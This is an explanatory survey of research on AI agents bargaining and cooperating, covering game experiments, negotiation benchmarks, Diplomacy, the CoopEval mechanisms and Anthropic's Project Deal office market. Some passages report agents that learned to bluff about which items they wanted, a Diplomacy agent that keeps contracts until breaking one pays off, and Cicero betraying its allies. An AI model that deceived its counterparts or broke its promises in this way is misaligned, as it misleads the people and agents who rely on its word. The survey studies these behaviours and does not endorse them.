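| Equal payoff | Column gets its way twice as often | 6.67 | 6.67 |

In the asymmetric versions, fewer than half of the pairs coordinated. Most of the pairs that coordinated chose equal payoffs or a compromise between equality and efficiency, and very few chose efficiency. In one earlier experiment with symmetric games, players took turns in more than 80% of cases.

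The order in which students played the versions also mattered. Half started with the most unequal version and moved towards the symmetric one, while the other half went in the opposite direction. The first group was more likely to equalize payoffs and less likely to take turns regardless of the payoffs. So a shared history can help strangers settle on a norm, but which norm they settle on depends on that history. Two separately trained agents may have learned from different histories.

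Early language models had trouble even with taking turns. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) paired GPT-4 with a partner that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, and changing the payoffs or the wording of the prompt didn't help. Asking a model to predict its partner's move before choosing its own improved coordination, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

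Later models varied widely in how well they coordinated. In the repeated games of *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 ended up almost perfectly coordinated, GPT-4o moderately so, and Llama 3.1 405B hardly at all. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that letting models communicate improved coordination in the Prisoner's Dilemma but tended to worsen it in the Battle of the Sexes, though it used fewer runs and its results differed greatly between languages.

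A model can also fail to coordinate with an exact copy of itself. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies did well when they only had to choose the same action, but some models did badly in the Battle of the Sexes, where one player has to insist and the other has to give way. Copies that reason alike can both insist or both give way, just as two people can both call back or both wait after a dropped phone call.

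These experiments didn't assign different welfare functions to the models, so they can't separate disagreement about fairness from simpler problems such as failing to alternate. They do suggest that one of the 2021 results may not carry over to language models. The Prisoner's Dilemma was easy for the small learning agents because their algorithms reliably found its one cooperative outcome, but language models often don't choose it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The models' scores in coordination games were fairly similar, between 0.62 and 0.85, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

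The choice of partner can affect the outcome as much as the choice of model. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes larger models that always cooperated with copies of themselves in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When they were paired with a small model that defected, every pair ended in mutual defection, which self-play tests would not have revealed.

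Affonso also had models from different companies play bargaining games against each other. Most of their demands were between 32% and 51% of the total, so most pairs would have added up to no more than the total. Models that cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not demand less.

Unequal stakes may be harder for language models, as they were for the students. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents whose valuations differed slightly acted alike, though one had to give up its best short-term move to do so. When the researchers widened the gap, the agents abruptly switched to selfish play.

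## Language models that bargain with private preferences

In the concert game, both agents could see the whole payoff table. Bargainers usually can't, but what they say to each other may reveal what they want. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to bargain in plain English without hand-written rules for turning sentences into offers.

In one negotiation task, two players see the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and these values add up to 10 for the whole pool. Some items are worth something to both players, so they can't both score 10. They chat until one of them declares a deal, and then each separately enters who gets what. If the entries differ, or if the players give up, both score 0.

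In one negotiation, an agent and a person had to divide three books, three hats and a ball. Each book was worth 1 to the agent and 2 to the person, each hat 2 to the agent and 1 to the person, and the ball 1 to both.

| The agent gets | The person gets | Points for the agent | Points for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 books, 3 hats | 1 book, the ball | 8 | 3 |
| 1 book, 3 hats, the ball | 2 books | 8 | 4 |
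| 3 hats, the ball | 3 books | 7 | 6 |
| 3 hats | 3 books, the ball | 6 | 7 |

At one point the agent offered the first division. This offer was dominated, or not Pareto-optimal, because the second division would have given the person one more point without lowering the agent's score. The person instead asked for all the books and left the agent the rest. The agent accepted this deal, which is Pareto-optimal.

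### Practice, planning and worthless books

The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 conversations between people hired online. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then had one copy of the network practise against another, rewarding it for the points it scored. Only one copy learned during this practice, because when both learned, their language drifted away from human language.

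The researchers also added planning. Before each message, the agent drafted ten candidates, simulated five possible continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the best expected score. The agents got these results against people:

| Agent | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Agent's points per deal | Agent's points per negotiation | Deals that were Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
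| Imitation only | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 | 66.2% |
| With practice | 67.3% | 6.4 | 4.3 | 69.1% |
| With planning | 72.1% | 7.1 | 5.2 | 78.3% |
| With both | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 | 82.4% |

The agent with both additions made the best deals, but people walked away so often that it earned slightly less overall than the agent that only imitated. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The simulated partner it had practised with gave in to this, but many people preferred to get nothing.

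Some agents also pretended to want items that were worth nothing to them. In one case there were four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats were worth anything to the agent. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it gave up the books and kept both hats, which gave it 10 points and the person 6. If they had taken one hat each, the agent would have scored 5 and the person 8.

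Lewis and colleagues found many cases like this and concluded that their agents had learned to deceive, although nobody had programmed them to. This may overstate what the agents learned, because the planning method searches for messages that lead to high scores and can find a useful bluff without modeling what the person believes.

### Words that bind nobody

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) studied whether agents that start without a language will develop one in order to bargain. The agents divided peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each knew only how much it valued each item, not how much the other did. Each negotiation lasted a random number of turns between 4 and 10, because with a fixed limit the first agent could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

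The agents could have two channels. One carried proposals, which were binding if the other side accepted them. The other carried cheap talk, which consisted of non-binding messages made of arbitrary symbols. If the proposal channel was closed, an agent had to accept or refuse the other's proposal without seeing it.

Selfish agents, whose reward was the value of their own items, made no use of the symbols. They got 75% of the largest possible joint reward with only the symbol channel, about the same as the 77% they got with no channel. With both channels open, they got 87%. Prosocial agents, whose reward was the sum of both agents' values, got 99% with only the symbol channel and 95% with no channel.

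To find out what the symbols meant, the researchers trained a classifier to guess the agents' hidden values from their messages. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. For prosocial agents, the classifier was right 81% of the time about the second agent's values but only 26% about the first agent's. One agent seems to have reported its values while the other worked out the best division. The selfish agents' messages revealed almost nothing about either side's values.

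This fits the economic theory of cheap talk, in which messages stop being useful once the sender's and listener's interests diverge far enough. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) mentions a similar failure among selfish agents in social dilemmas. Cao and colleagues suspect that selfish agents might learn to communicate if they met repeatedly and could punish lies.

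Being prosocial is also risky among strangers. In another experiment, a selfish agent learned to bargain in a group of ten agents, only one of which was prosocial. When the selfish agent moved first and could use only proposals, it took 81% of the value available to it from the prosocial agent. When the agents were labelled, so that it could recognise the prosocial one, it took 96%.

### Six parties and an airport

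Language models start with a language whose words already have meanings, so researchers can test how well the models use it. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2024) adapts an exercise from negotiation courses in which six parties discuss a project such as an airport. One party proposes the project, another funds it, and the others include parties that would benefit and opponents such as environmentalists.

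The parties must settle five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options, with a maximum total of 100, and a secret threshold. A deal passes if at least five parties, including the proposer and the funder, score it above their thresholds. About 55 deals pass. Each agent speaks four times and sees only the last six messages. The proposer then makes a final offer, and if it doesn't pass, each party gets a fallback score, usually equal to its threshold.

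The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mixtral 8x7B and three versions of Llama. With the best prompt, GPT-4 agents reached a passing deal in 81% of games and a deal that satisfied all six parties in 33%. GPT-3.5 agents reached these outcomes in at most 20% and 8% of games, respectively.

In some games, Abdelnabi and colleagues told one agent to be greedy, meaning that it should maximize its own score while still aiming for a deal. The other agents were told to compromise and didn't know about the greedy agent's instructions. The researchers found that a greedy agent could get the others to give more weight to its demands.

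In other games, one agent tried to sabotage the negotiation. Its fallback score was higher than its score from any possible deal. It was instructed to isolate one party by pushing for deals that this party would oppose but the others might support, so it could build a coalition against that party.

*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) later cast doubt on what these games measure, because agents did just as well when they could not communicate. Larger models still beat the smaller ones, except GPT-4o Mini. Neither study included models from 2026.

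The shared background may explain why silence did not hurt performance. All the agents know who the parties are, and the secret scores follow from the parties' likely goals, so a model can guess without asking that environmentalists want strict environmental protection. The proposer also needs to find only one of the 55 or so passing deals, and the success rate counts a barely acceptable deal the same as an excellent one.

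### Closing almost every deal

When two language models bargain badly, it can be hard to tell which one caused the poor result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* by having 13 models bargain with a simulated opponent. Their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, covers only bargaining over a single price.

The simulated opponent has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a stance, which can be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Fixed formulas determine its offers, and GPT-5.2 only puts them into words. Every model played the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no price that suited both sides. The table shows some of the results for the other 1,200.

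| Agent | Deals closed | Agent's share of the gain in closed deals | Agent's share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
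| Fixed rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

The fixed rule concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with every offer. An agent can close nearly every deal by conceding, and this rule closed as many as any language model. But it got a smaller share of the gain than all of them except GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model.

To find out why some models fell short of a computed optimum, Zhang and colleagues also gave them extra information. In one version, the model received the exact probability of each possible opponent type, given everything the opponent had done so far. In another, it was told the true type.

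Giving Claude Opus 4.6 the exact probabilities closed 18% of its gap to the optimum, and telling it the opponent's type closed another 53%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the probabilities closed 1%. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the probabilities, and 98% of its gap remained even when it knew the type. Grok 4.20 guessed most accurately about its opponents but ranked ninth in the share of the gain it got, because the models also had to turn what they knew into better offers.

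All 13 models got a smaller share, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, when the opponent's wording revealed its stance. According to Zhang and colleagues, the models conceded too much in response to friendly words and coped badly with pressure. A skilled negotiator should have benefited from the information in the wording, but these models would have done better to ignore it, as Cao's selfish agents did.

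Real opponents don't follow fixed formulas, so the exact shares may not carry over to other settings. The ranking seems more likely to hold, because the order of the 11 retested models hardly changed when the researchers replaced the invented prices with ones based on Amazon's price history.

### Contracts with several terms

When two agents negotiate only a price, they lose possible gains only by missing a deal, but when they negotiate several terms, they can both willingly sign a contract and still miss much of what they could have gained. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flat rental. Some tasks have one buyer and one seller, and others have several buyers, several sellers or both.

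The agents see pictures and descriptions of the product. Each has a private price limit and private values for other terms, such as delivery speed or the length of a lease. Every message includes a complete contract, and the agents have a deal if both propose the same one within 20 rounds.

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a lamp and the seller needs at least $70. Fast delivery is worth $15 to the buyer and costs the seller $5. The right to return the lamp is worth $4 to the buyer and costs the seller $10.

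| Contract | Gain to buyer | Gain to seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $85, slow delivery, returns | $19 | $5 | $24 |
| $85, fast delivery, no returns | $30 | $10 | $40 |
| $95, fast delivery, no returns | $20 | $20 | $40 |

The first contract leaves both sides better off than no deal, so it would count as a success if we measured only the number of closed deals. But it achieves only 60% of the possible gain, and both sides would prefer either of the other contracts. The size of the total gain depends on the terms other than price, which affects only how the two sides divide it.

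AgenticPay's main score for a contract that leaves neither side worse off than no deal is

**(20 + 320 × buyer's share × seller's share) × 0.99^(round − 1)**

Each share is a fraction of the largest possible joint gain. A contract that realises the whole gain and splits it equally in the first round scores 100. In the first round, the three lamp contracts would score 39, 80 and 100. Liu and colleagues had each of five models play both buyers and sellers:

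| Model | Negotiations that timed out | Average rounds | Score with one buyer and one seller | Score in larger markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 5.7 | 47.3 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 4.5 | 36.8 | 35.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 6.6 | 35.3 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 5.7% | 3.2 | 30.9 | 23.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 3.2 | 31.5 | 20.0 |

Few negotiations timed out, but the average agreement realised only 57% to 67% of the possible gain, depending on the model. The first lamp contract is therefore fairly typical. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the maximum most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4, but many of Claude's near-maximum agreements were lopsided.

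Liu and colleagues call an agreement both fair and efficient if it comes within five percentage points of the maximum gain and the product of the two shares is at least 0.20. This standard of fairness is not very strict, since agents that realise the whole gain can split it 72 to 28 and still pass. Even so, no model passed in more than 8.9% of its agreements.

An uneven split may not be a mistake. The prompts tell the buyer to look for a good deal and the seller to maximize profit "while being reasonable", so a buyer that gets 80% of the gain has arguably done its job. Waste is harder to defend, because both principals would gain from removing it at a suitable price.

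### Four ways to lose value

**Arithmetic errors** have declined the most. In the airport games, GPT-3.5 proposed deals below its own threshold 19% of the time even with its most successful prompt, compared with 1.4% for GPT-4. In TERMS-Bench, 12 of the 13 models never agreed to a price when no price could suit both sides, and the other, Qwen3.6-Plus, did so in 0.17% of cases.

Smaller models still have trouble when the calculations get harder. In a version of TERMS-Bench where merchants had to account for resale values, delivery costs and overheads, 32.6% of the deals GPT-4o-mini closed lost money.

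InternVL3-38B seems to have a similar problem in AgenticPay. Its agreements realised 57% of the possible gain on average, but the average falls to 29% if failed negotiations and contracts that hurt one side count as zero. Timeouts alone would lower it only to about 52%, so presumably many of its contracts left one side worse off than no deal.

Language models still often **accept dominated deals**. In the 2017 task, 76.9% of deals between people were Pareto-optimal, while even the best model in AgenticPay came close to the maximum in only about a fifth of its agreements. The tasks differ too much to show that models are worse than people. Poor contract terms were also the largest source of loss other than delay in Liang and Xu's supply-chain game, so the problem is not limited to one benchmark.

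**Poor inference of the other side's priorities** probably explains part of this. GPT-4's success rate in the airport games fell from 81% to 60% when the researchers removed the prompt instruction to infer other parties' preferences. In AgenticPay, the agents write private notes about their opponent before each message. Without these notes, Qwen's score fell from 30.9 to 27.4 with one buyer and one seller, and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets.

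However, the template for these notes covers the opponent's price limit and strategy, but not the terms that matter most to the opponent. The agents also have instructions to keep their preferences confidential, which makes it harder to discover that one side cares about fast delivery and the other about avoiding returns. Some of the waste may therefore come from the instructions rather than the models. A more elaborate method, which simulates the opponent's replies, raised Qwen's score by only 1.4 points on a subset of the tasks.

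**Yielding too soon** leaves an agent's principal with a smaller share, even when the deal wastes none of the possible gain. In negotiations with people, the 2017 agent that only imitated them averaged 5.3 turns, compared with 7.2 for the one with practice and planning. Most of the 2026 models are much tougher than the fixed rule in TERMS-Bench, but newer versions don't always hold out for more. GPT-5.5 got a larger share than GPT-5.4, while Claude Opus 4.7 got a smaller one than Claude Opus 4.6. Being tough can also still lose deals. GLM-5.1 got the largest share of the gain in the deals it closed, but it closed fewer than any other model except GPT-4o-mini.

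## Agreements that can be broken: contracts, mediators and reputation

Most of the agents described so far did not have to account for what happens after a deal, because promises were binding or the experiment ended once both sides had agreed. But if North can keep the harvester for longer than agreed, South has reason to doubt any deal that gives North the harvester first, and may refuse one that would have helped both farms.

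### Promises in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each try to control most of the supply centres on a map of Europe. Players can negotiate before every turn, but they all move at the same time and are free to break their promises. Units often need support from another player's units to advance, so players depend on allies whom they will eventually have to beat.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, worked with programs that already played well without communicating. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, let these programs make two kinds of contract for the coming turn:

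- **Peace contracts:** neither player attacks the other's units or supply centres, or helps anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it.
- **Contracts that fix moves:** two players specify what every one of their units will do. Each player can propose one such contract to every other player, then picks one from those it has sent or received. The contract takes effect only if both pick it.

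To find a good contract of the second kind, an agent simulates the next turn under many candidates, estimates both players' chances of winning, and looks for the candidate with the largest Nash product. The disagreement point accounts for the possibility that either player will make a deal with someone else. These agents do not have to guess each other's goals, since everyone wants to win and the same neural network estimates every player's chances.

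When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won more often than silent ones: up to 2.49 times as often with contracts that fixed moves, and up to 56% more often with peace contracts. The researchers then added agents that could break their contracts. The more sophisticated kind signed a contract, assumed its partner would keep it, and chose the best move against that partner. It won two to three times as often as agents that kept their contracts.

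One defence was to stop making deals with any player that had broken one. This reduced the advantage of breaking contracts, but punishing the breakers worked better. A sanctioning agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning minus the contract-breaker's. It would accept a move that lowers its own chance by 2 percentage points if that lowers the breaker's by 5. When sanctioning agents were in the majority, they won much more often than contract-breakers did.

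Kramár and colleagues then optimised a contract-breaker to play against six sanctioning agents. It learned to wait until it had a lot to gain and the other agents were too weak to retaliate. It kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its other contracts, and won 1.7% and 1.0% more often than the sanctioning agents, respectively. It won 53% of the games in which it broke a peace contract, and it broke the contract on turn 82 of 101 on average. An almost perfect record is therefore weak evidence that an agent will keep its next contract when it has a lot to gain by breaking it.

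Punishment also hurts the agent that carries it out, so each agent would rather leave it to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was close to an equilibrium but not at one, and that the agents might gradually stop punishing if they kept learning.

Meta's Cicero negotiated with human Diplomacy players in ordinary language. According to *AI Deception* (2023), game transcripts show that it broke deals and betrayed allies once they were no longer useful, although its developers described it as "largely honest and helpful".

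### Four ways to make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four cooperation mechanisms, which change a game's rules to make cooperation rational without changing the agents' goals. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

**Repetition** lets the same players meet again. In CoopEval, each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Suppose Column cooperates until Row defects, then defects forever. If Row always cooperates, it expects a total of 5 × 2 = 10. If Row always defects, it gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + 4 × 1 = 7. Cooperating is worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least 50%.

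With **reputation**, players change partners every round but can see part of their new partner's history. The same calculation applies if future partners refuse to cooperate with a known cheat. However, a defection in Row's record might mean that Row cheated an honest partner or punished a dishonest one. CoopEval therefore has two versions. In one, players see only their partner's recent rounds. In the other, they also see the recent rounds of that partner's earlier partners, and so on.

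**Mediation** lets players hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Row's payoffs are then:

| | Column delegates | Column cooperates by itself | Column defects by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Row cooperates by itself | 0 | 2 | 0 |
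| Row defects by itself | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Row never does worse by delegating, and does better if Column also delegates.

**Contracting** adds payments that depend on what the players do. Suppose a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 2. The payoffs to Row and Column become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Row defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each player now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperation the better choice. Nobody pays if both cooperate, but someone must be able to collect the payment if one defects.

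In the experiments, the models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, then voted for the proposals it approved of. Players could still reject the winning contract or refuse to delegate to the winning mediator.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in a wide range of games. If every player strictly prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism has an equilibrium that gives the players the payoffs of that better outcome. For repetition and reputation, this holds only if further rounds are likely enough. The proofs use the threat of returning to the worse equilibrium if anyone deviates.

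The result is weaker for the shorter reputation record, because the equilibrium may rely on threats a player would not want to carry out. The same is true of repetition and both kinds of reputation when players see only a limited number of past rounds, as in the main experiments, where they saw three.

The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium players should choose. Universal defection is still an equilibrium under every mechanism. If several outcomes are better for everyone, the mechanisms can support each of them, so the players still have a bargaining problem.

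### How the language models did

CoopEval tested Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B. These six agents made more than 50,000 decisions in five games. They were instructed to maximize their own points and weren't given the names of the games.

Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the games were a small Traveler's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and Stag Hunt. In the public goods game, three players can contribute to a pot that grows by half and is then split equally. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money and the other decides whether to share the returns. Stag Hunt served as a check, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium there.

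The table covers the four social dilemmas. A score of 0 means the agents did as well as if everyone had defected, and 1 means they did as well as if everyone had cooperated.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not measured |
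| Reputation, shorter record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracting | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost all the time. Contracting had the highest average, but it led mediation mainly because of the public goods game. In the other three games, contracting averaged 0.78 and mediation 0.77. Repetition did poorly in the public goods game, probably because a player who stops contributing to punish one free-rider also hurts the third player.

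Contracts can also redistribute the gains. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have got if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have got if everyone had contributed. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting. They ran each combination of models only three times, and Claude's result varied a lot.

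The last column of the table comes from a simulation of evolutionary selection. All six agents start equally common, and those that earn more points gradually become more common. Without a mechanism, selection eliminates GPT-4o because the others exploit it. With repetition, mediation or contracting, the agents that cooperate well with each other take over, and the score rises almost to 1. Reputation has no score because the simulation needs a payoff for each fixed combination of agents, and under reputation partners change every round.

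This result is encouraging, but selection was limited to the six existing agents. The contract-breaker that beat the sanctioning agents in Diplomacy had been optimised against them, and CoopEval included no such agent.

### Why reputation did worst

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and act on it. A contract states the new incentives explicitly, and with mediation, an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to interpret a history, predict what its partner will do and choose a response.

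The models' reasoning fits this explanation. Under the reputation mechanism, the models mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of their decisions, far more often than under the other mechanisms. They even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Reputation also tended to work better when the models saw fewer past rounds.

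The evidence that a longer record does harm is weaker. Most of the gap between the two averages comes from the trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues varied the number of visible rounds and the chance of another round, and the longer record did better in two of the five settings, worse in two and about the same in one.

Legibility also can't explain why contracts produced the lowest scores of any mechanism in Stag Hunt. The average payoff was 4.33 out of 5 with contracts, 4.96 and 4.89 with the two reputation records, and 3.67 with no mechanism. GPT-4o and Qwen did particularly badly with contracts, which may have been too complicated for them.

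Another possible explanation is that the mechanisms require different amounts of trust in other players. A good contract makes cooperation the better choice whatever the others do, but under repetition or reputation, cooperation is better only if the others reward it and punish defection. The theorem treats the four mechanisms alike because it covers only whether a cooperative equilibrium exists, not how confident a player must be that the others will play it.

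Tewolde himself cautions that implementation matters too, and CoopEval tested only one or two versions of each mechanism. Voting may have helped mediation and contracting by letting one good proposal serve everybody. Players in the reputation games had no way to agree on what counts as bad behaviour, and a reputation system with an agreed norm might do much better.

### Cooperating with a similar agent

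The companion study *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents cooperate when they learn that they are alike, an idea the Stanford group had used in the 1980s. It gave nine language models a score from 0% to 100% for their similarity to the other player in a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

Six of the models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and most of the change had occurred by a score of 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every score.

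Kundu and colleagues model this reasoning with a similarity equilibrium. Suppose both players plan to cooperate, and Row thinks that if it switches to defecting, Column will also switch with probability b. Row expects 3(1 − b) + b = 3 − 2b from switching, compared with 2 from cooperating. If both plan to defect, Row expects 2b from switching to cooperation, compared with 1 from defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only similarity equilibrium when b is above 1/2.

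The score should matter only if it helps predict how the other player will behave in the game. The researchers told five of the models that the score came from a particular test, such as moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire or hard exam questions, but the choice of test made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored those scores, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

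Models also overestimated how similar they were. Their answers to the exam questions often differed, and when they received similarity scores based on those answers, they almost always defected and averaged 1.02 points. When they judged their similarity themselves from each other's answers and reasoning, they averaged 1.62. They did better only because they believed they were more alike than their answers suggested. An agent that learned to sound similar could exploit this belief.

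Scores based on the moral dilemmas and the personality test achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. Kundu and colleagues rank this second among the mechanisms, just ahead of mediation, but their ranking compares results from the Prisoner's Dilemma with CoopEval's averages over four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, repetition achieved 77%, mediation 83% and contracting 84%, so the similarity scores would come fourth. The two studies also used somewhat different models.

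### If the payoffs were private

CoopEval's prompts tell every player the payoffs of all the players. The mechanisms might work quite differently for agents that know only their own.

Suppose a lone defection is worth 7 to Row, but Column thinks it is worth 3. In the repeated game, Row expects 7 + 4 = 11 from defecting immediately and 10 from cooperating, so it defects. Column gets 0 in that round and could not have predicted the defection.

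The contract from earlier doesn't deter Row either, because Row still has 5 points left after transferring 2 to Column. However, the transfer leaves Column with the same 2 points it would have got from mutual cooperation. Mediation still works, because if Column delegates and Row doesn't, the mediator defects on Column's behalf, so Row can't exploit Column.

Private payoffs are a bigger problem when the agents first have to choose what to enforce. A mediator for the two farms would have to pick one of the deals B, C and E, and South could gain by misreporting its utilities. When agents rely on reputation, a partner who doesn't know an agent's goals may not be able to tell whether one of the agent's past actions was cheating, punishment or an attempt at a fairer division. The similarity equilibrium assumes a symmetric game, so it would need a new definition for agents with different goals.

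To test for these problems, researchers could show each model only its own payoffs and a list of the other's possible payoffs. The games should have several efficient outcomes that the models rank differently, and the models should be able to lie to mediators and in contract proposals. Researchers could then measure how often lying benefits the liar and compare the models' gains with the most that any protocol could achieve under the same uncertainty. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that this limit can be lower than full cooperation even when every agreement is enforceable.

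## Agents that trade for people

In most experiments with language models so far, researchers gave each agent its goals as numbers. Someone selling an old snowboard usually hasn't put her goals in that form, so her agent has to find out what she wants before it can bargain for her, and it may learn only part of it.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market in which the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees at its San Francisco office in December 2025. The agents listed over 500 items and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

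### A market in an office

Each employee first talked with Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned each employee's answers into instructions for their agent and gave every employee a $100 budget.

The agents traded in a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system. A program gave them turns in random order. On its turn, an agent could post an item, make an offer for someone else's item or close a deal. The agents wrote in ordinary English, with no fixed protocol for offers and counteroffers. An agent could read the others' posts, but its instructions covered only its own owner's wishes. Owners could not step in or approve a deal, and Anthropic does not recommend this arrangement outside an experiment.

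The deals were easy to enforce. The employees exchanged the goods in person, so a seller who backed out would have had to explain this to a colleague. Anthropic handled the payments by giving each employee a gift card for the original $100, plus their sales and minus their purchases.

One employee, Rowan, wanted his agent to talk like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent posted that it was looking for a bike and had up to $100 to spend. Another agent, acting for Celine, offered a folding bike in poor condition for about $75. Rowan's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. Rowan's agent had announced his whole budget before anyone made an offer, which a seller could have used against him, but Celine's agent didn't.

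### The same bike for $38 or $65

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees did not know how the runs differed. They learned only after a survey that the real run had used only Opus. Nobody therefore lost real money by having Haiku.

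| Measure | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | yes |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | no |
| Selling price of 44 items that each model sold once in the mixed runs | $3.64 higher | yes |
| Selling price, all four runs | $2.68 higher | yes |
| Price paid as a buyer, all four runs | $2.45 lower | yes |
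| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | no |

These differences are large for this market, where the median price was $12 and the average employee took part in 5.4 deals in the real run. Rowan paid $65 for his bike when Opus sold it but $38 when Haiku did. Opus also asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and let several buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35.

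The evidence is stronger for the number of deals than for the prices. Models were assigned to people at random, but the price comparisons cover only items that sold, and Opus may have been better at finding keen buyers. Anthropic acknowledges that this could exaggerate the effect on prices.

Either price for the bike may have left both Celine and Rowan better off. Suppose, for illustration, that Celine would have accepted as little as $30 and Rowan would have paid up to $90. The sale creates a gain of $60 at either price. At $65, Celine gets $35 of it and Rowan gets $25. At $38, she gets $8 and he gets $52. Both deals are individually rational and Pareto-optimal, so checking for those properties would not reveal that Celine had a weak agent.

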